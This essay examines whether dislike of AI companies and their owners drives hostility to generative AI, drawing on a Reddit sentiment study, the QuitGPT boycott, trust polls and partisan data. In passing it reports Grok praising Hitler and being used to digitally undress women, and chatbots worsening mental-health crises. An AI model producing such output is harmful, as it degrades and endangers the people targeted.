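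Altman became a public figure in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed him, saying he was "not consistently candid in his communications". Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Six months later he was in a dispute with the actress Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced an AI companion in the film *Her*. Johansson said Altman had asked her to voice ChatGPT and she had refused. She then heard "Sky", one of ChatGPT's voices, in a demonstration of the new GPT-4o model, and was angry at how much it sounded like her. Altman had posted the single word "her" on the day of the demonstration.

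OpenAI withdrew the voice but said that another actress had recorded it in her natural voice. According to *The Washington Post*, OpenAI had hired that actress months before Altman first approached Johansson. If so, the company probably didn't copy anyone. But the story closely matched what artists had been saying for two years, that AI companies take what they want whether or not people agree, and Altman's post made the story easy to believe.

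### The shadow of NFTs

Another association, with NFTs, fits the autumn of 2022 better. NFTs are blockchain records that mark someone as the owner of a digital item, often a picture, and speculators spent billions of dollars on them in 2021. Anyone could make one from a picture found online. Artists kept discovering their own work for sale, and DeviantArt built a tool that searched NFT markets for copies of its members' pictures. In January 2022 OpenSea, the largest market, said that more than 80 per cent of the NFTs made with its free tool were plagiarised, fake or spam. Prices collapsed that spring, a few months before Midjourney and Stable Diffusion opened to the public.

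So when strangers again made money from pictures they had found on the web and called it the future of art, many artists felt they had heard this before. Some of the same people and businesses were involved. Altman co-founded Worldcoin, which gives cryptocurrency to people who let it scan their eyes. CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI companies, began as a cryptocurrency miner. Donald Trump later appointed an "AI and crypto czar". The insult "AI bro" was adapted from "crypto bro".

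Critics may also have carried over an argument about energy use from NFTs to AI image generators. NFTs on the Ethereum blockchain used a great deal of electricity until September 2022, when Ethereum changed how it worked and cut its consumption by more than 99 per cent. The objection was much weaker against the image generators of 2022, so some people may have kept making it out of habit.

Surveys of game developers are evidence against the idea that dislike of NFTs simply carried over to generative AI. In the GDC survey of early 2022, 70 per cent said that their studio had no interest in NFTs. Two years later, only 18 per cent expected generative AI to have a negative effect on their industry, and that share did not pass half until 2026. Nobody seems to have checked whether the accounts that mocked NFTs in 2021 were early to attack AI pictures in 2022.

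### What Reddit users thought of each company

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of companies. It covers 668,063 posts written between October 2022 and December 2025 in 20 subreddits about AI companies and their chatbots. A language model identified which company or model each post mentioned and, if the post mentioned only one, judged whether it was positive, neutral or negative about it. The language model scored 0.82 out of 1 when checked against 150 posts labelled by hand, which is good enough to detect large differences but not small ones.

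Over the whole period, 38 per cent of posts were negative and 20 per cent positive. The negative share of posts about OpenAI rose from 27 per cent in late 2022 to 46 per cent in late 2025, mostly replacing neutral posts. Posts about Google changed in a similar way, but more slowly. Among posts about Anthropic, the positive share rose from roughly 20 to 35 per cent between late 2023 and late 2025, and the negative share fell from 49 to 27 per cent.

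A general souring on AI can't explain both trends, since the companies sell similar chatbots to similar people. This supports the claim that the company matters, but it doesn't show that people were reacting to the company's character. Rahimzadeh and colleagues also compared posts from before and after each new model, and the largest changes had fairly mundane causes.

| Release | Change in positive posts | Change in negative posts | What people wrote about |
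|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | −8.1 points | +16.0 points | Errors and downtime, censorship, admiration for the engineering |
| Grok 3, February 2025 | +4.2 | +8.0 | Unmet promises, unreliable service, Elon Musk |
| Claude 4, May 2025 | +5.3 | −10.5 | Claude Code and programming |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | −3.5 | +10.3 | The loss of GPT-4o, worse performance |

Anthropic's best month on Reddit came when it opened Claude Code, its coding agent, to everyone alongside Claude 4. In samples of 100 posts, Claude Code came up 13 times before the release and 64 times after. People kept complaining about prices and usage limits. When Anthropic released Claude 4.1 without a comparable new product, the share of negative posts rose by 6.4 percentage points.

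OpenAI's reputation suffered most when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Some people had built their work around the old model, and others were attached to it as a companion. Rahimzadeh and colleagues cite a study by Lai in which users described the change as losing a friend. Like AI Dungeon's players four years earlier, these users loved the tool but were angry at the company that owned it. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.1, calmed users on the forums but didn't make them enthusiastic.

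The Johansson dispute drew surprisingly little attention in the posts. After the GPT-4o demonstration, the share of posts about a gap between promises and reality rose by 19.4 percentage points, the largest jump of any theme around any release. People mostly wanted to know why they couldn't yet use the features they had just seen. Some mentioned *Her* and the Sky voice, often with excitement about talking to a machine more naturally. Posts about OpenAI had been growing more negative for about 14 months before the demonstration.

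Anthropic's rise could also reflect differences in who was posting. Claude Code attracted programmers who had chosen to pay for it, while ChatGPT's audience widened to include nearly everyone. The researchers counted posts, not people, so a ChatGPT fan who moved to Claude would improve Anthropic's figures and worsen OpenAI's without liking AI any more or less. People also tend to post about a service when it breaks. The 20 forums are for chatbot users, so artists who reject chatbots hardly appear.

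The data end in December 2025, two months before Anthropic's quarrel with the American government gave it a political reputation, so the quarrel cannot explain why Reddit users warmed to Claude.

### Elon Musk and Grok

Grok 3 is the clearest case in the study of an owner affecting how people received a product. It was the only release after which positive and negative posts both rose noticeably, and the number of posts mentioning it or its maker alone went from 331 to 1,839. Users repeatedly brought up Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok. He had advertised it as "maximally truth-seeking", people argued about whether its hidden instructions protected him from criticism, and he was then cutting government agencies for Trump. Users also complained about ordinary problems such as downtime.

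In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in public posts on X. Around the turn of 2026, people used it to digitally undress women in photographs, which led several governments to investigate or block it. These scandals gave people new reasons to dislike Grok. They probably also somewhat hurt opinion of AI in general, since Grok answers in public on a large social network, but nobody appears to have measured how much.

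Musk's example doesn't apply to the original revolt, because he had no AI company in 2022. Polls about him are also weak evidence of opinion on generative AI. In a Pew survey early in 2025, 54 per cent of Americans had an unfavourable view of Musk and 67 per cent had an unfavourable view of Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. Both men run AI companies, but people had formed their opinions of them based on cars, Facebook and politics.

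### QuitGPT

By 2025 the industry's leaders were openly close to the Trump administration. Altman gave a million dollars to Trump's inaugural fund, and the day after the inauguration he joined Trump at the White House to announce a programme to build data centres. A year later these ties led to the largest boycott of an AI product so far.

QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott ChatGPT, began when public records revealed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Trump, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. The organisers had expected the donation to be a huge story. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview published by Psst.org, a non-profit that helps technology workers disclose wrongdoing, they said that friends who heard about it offered to switch. One of their first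 Instagram posts got 20 million views.

The Brockmans donated their own money. Everything PR's *Does ChatGPT Donate to Trump?* (2026) says that OpenAI itself has given nothing to such funds, and that the couple gave another $25 million to Leading the Future, a group of funds concerned with AI. Boycotters saw little difference between the couple's donations and the company's. Alfred Stephen, a freelance software developer quoted by Futurism, called the donation "the straw that broke the camel's back", which suggests he already had complaints. The organisers' other complaints included the use of an OpenAI-powered tool by ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, and chatbots that worsen mental-health crises.

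The boycott grew much larger at the end of February 2026 because of a dispute over military contracts. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to let its models be used for "all lawful purposes", which could have included surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. Trump called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company" and told federal agencies to phase out its products. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that within hours Altman announced that OpenAI had a deal with the Pentagon. Altman said the contract contained the same limits Anthropic had asked for, but many users accused him of opportunism because he had just supported Anthropic's position.

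On 28 February, American removals of the ChatGPT app were 295 per cent higher than the day before, according to Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, an analysis by the data company Sensor Tower. One-star reviews rose by 775 per cent that day, doubled on the next and reached over 5,000 on the Monday, 480 per cent more than on Sunday. Working backwards gives the number on the Friday before:

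5,000 ÷ 5.8 ÷ 2 ÷ 8.75 = about 49

These percentages are huge partly because the app normally got very few bad reviews. The effect on use was much smaller. ChatGPT had only about 2 per cent fewer daily American users than in the previous week, though visits to its website were down 17 per cent, and its worldwide users rose by 3 per cent on the Monday. Claude went to the top of Apple's app chart, but ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times larger. Claude had already been climbing since January, helped by Super Bowl advertisements that mocked advertising in ChatGPT.

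The campaign's own numbers are hard to pin down. Bregman (2026), in *Quit ChatGPT*, a column by the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman in *The Guardian*, put the number of participants at more than a million on 4 March. The organisers later told Psst.org that 4.5 million had joined through social media and a petition, and that they had directly caused over 200,000 cancellations. Psst.org hadn't verified either figure. Everything PR's headline gives 700,000 pledges. Even 4.5 million would be only about 0.6 per cent of the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in October 2025. And 200,000 cancelled subscriptions at $20 a month would cost the company

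200,000 × 20 = $4 million a month

which OpenAI would hardly notice, though the publicity may have cost it more.

The QuitGPT campaign is strong evidence that some people object to an AI tool's owner rather than to the tool. Its organisers said, "we are not an anti-AI movement". They promised to stop once OpenAI's executives gave up political donations and the company refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. A forum post called *QuitGPT* urged people to move to Gemini, Claude or open-source chatbots. None of the demands concerned artists, training data or jobs, and customers switching to Gemini would not address an illustrator's complaint about copying.

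But the boycott could only recruit people who used the product, so its supporters' attitudes to AI can't represent those of people who had refused chatbots from the start.

Other boycotts had wider targets. The marketing professor Scott Galloway asked people to leave ten companies, including Netflix, Uber and Amazon, that he thought had too much influence over the economy and Trump (Fortune, 2026). QuitGPT's organisers say he later concentrated on ChatGPT. For Galloway's followers, OpenAI was one target among several large technology companies. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Tom's Guide) reports that by June, when OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, QuitGPT was also arguing that the company had too much power.

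In September Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, went further and called on the public to boycott all generative AI. *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) argued that the leading companies were, by their own admission, doing something dangerous without consent. His main evidence was a post by an employee of Anthropic, which had gained the most from QuitGPT but was also a target of this boycott.

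### How much do people trust the companies?

About three in five Britons have a negative opinion of AI companies (Hale, 2026, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*). Tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular (YouGov, *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*). Yet half of Britons use AI every week (YouGov, *Britons are concerned about AI*).

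Britons don't seem especially fond of the technology either. In a King's College London survey, 29 per cent felt positive about "AI", compared with 51 per cent for wind turbines. To find out whether they dislike the makers of chatbots more than the chatbots themselves, a survey would have to ask the same people about both, on the same scale.

Distrust of the companies also shows in support for regulation. According to TechRound, polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of data and AI, found that 89 per cent of respondents wanted an independent regulator with enforcement powers. A smaller share dislike AI companies, so some people who have nothing against the companies must still want them supervised.

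Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) measured net trust in the United States, meaning the share of people who trusted each person or organisation minus the share who distrusted them. Only respondents themselves (+16), their family (+7) and their friends (+5) scored above zero. Everyone else scored below zero, including AI companies and news organisations, and distrust of AI companies was therefore not unusual.

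Americans distinguish between the companies. Axios (2026) reports that Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th in the yearly Axios Harris poll, which ranks the reputations of the 100 most visible firms. The two companies' chatbots are similar and both learned from other people's writing, so the gap must come largely from something else. It may reflect who gave the scores, because Harris asks people to rate companies they know. Many more people know OpenAI, and those who know Anthropic probably include a lot of keen AI users.

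In Britain, YouGov found that people who knew of ChatGPT thought better of it than of the average AI brand in almost every respect, despite the court battle between Altman and Musk and other controversies. Press distrust of a chief executive apparently does not always stop people from liking the company's product.

### Did Democrats turn against AI because of Trump?

American Democrats have become more worried about AI since 2023 while Republicans have become less so, and the industry's close ties to Trump are an obvious possible cause. The Axios Harris poll provides some evidence for this. In 2024 OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by 2026 the gap was 12 points. The gap for Anthropic, which Trump had publicly attacked, was one point.

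The Harris Poll's chief executive, John Gerzema, said that AI firms other than Anthropic had "all shifted to the right". But The Washington Times notes that this was the first year the poll included Anthropic, so nobody can know whether its partisan gap had changed. The gaps also widened for TikTok, Meta and X, which are mainly social networks, so the shift seems to have more to do with their owners' politics than with what generative AI can do.

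The Washington Times wrote that Democrats now had "almost no favorable view" of AI companies, which greatly overstates the poll's findings. In the same poll, 35 per cent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, modestly fewer than the 44 per cent of Republicans who said so.

Trump can't be the whole explanation, since much of the rise in Democrats' worry came before he returned to office. Age may matter too, because young Americans lean Democratic and fear for entry-level jobs. Among Generation Z, 42 per cent expected AI to harm jobs and wages for people like them, compared with 33 per cent of millennials. Some of the apparent party gap could be an age gap, which researchers could check by comparing Democrats and Republicans of the same age.

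Republicans became less worried about AI between 2023 and 2025, probably because their own president now championed it, since AI hadn't become obviously safer or better for workers. Trust in the government's ability to regulate AI also shifted along party lines.

An experiment could separate opinions of the company from opinions of the technology. Researchers could tell a random half of a sample about the Brockmans' donation, then ask everyone about OpenAI and about chatbots in general. If Democrats who had read about the donation rated only OpenAI lower, political association would explain little of their worry about AI. If they rated all chatbots lower, it could explain a lot. A change of party in the White House would be a natural experiment on the same question, if the next administration were less friendly to the industry.

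### Goodwill spent before 2022

What other technology companies did earlier may also have hurt opinion of AI companies. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country fell from 71 per cent in 2015 to 50 per cent in 2019, after scandals over private data and false news on Facebook but before ChatGPT was released. Psst.org makes this connection in the introduction to its QuitGPT interview, which refers to Google's old slogan "Don't be Evil".

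When DeviantArt launched DreamUp, many artists immediately concluded that the company had trained it on their pictures, and few believed its denial. They may have been quick to assume the worst because they had spent twenty years watching free sites fill up with advertising and then sell their users' data.

Low trust can't explain the timing, however, because trust had already fallen when people welcomed AI Dungeon in 2019, CLIP in 2021 and DALL·E mini in June 2022. It probably made the reaction harsher without causing it. American attitudes to AI were improving until 2025, rather than steadily declining. When they cooled in 2026, young people also became more sceptical of how businesses use AI (Gallup, 2026). Because opinions of AI and of the businesses using it shifted together, it is difficult to say which influenced the other.

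### Models with no famous owner

Dislike of the owners was probably not the main cause of the hostility, because people were also hostile to models with little-known owners. Few people had heard of Stability AI when it released Stable Diffusion in August 2022, and the company gave the model away, but artists were suing it within five months. Forum rules against AI pictures seldom make an exception for people who run a free model at home, and the moderators of r/opensource barred AI projects whose code was open to everyone.

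DeepSeek R1, a freely downloadable model from a Chinese company that most Americans had never heard of, produced the most negative reaction in the Reddit study. But most of the complaints came from people who couldn't get into DeepSeek's own overloaded service. Posts about running the model privately were neutral in tone.

Suspicion of companies could explain opposition to Stability AI, a business that raised about $100 million in October 2022, but not opposition to LAION, the non-profit behind Stable Diffusion's training data, which had no product to sell. The photographer Robert Kneschke found his pictures in LAION's dataset and asked for their removal. When LAION refused, he sued in Hamburg and lost in 2024.
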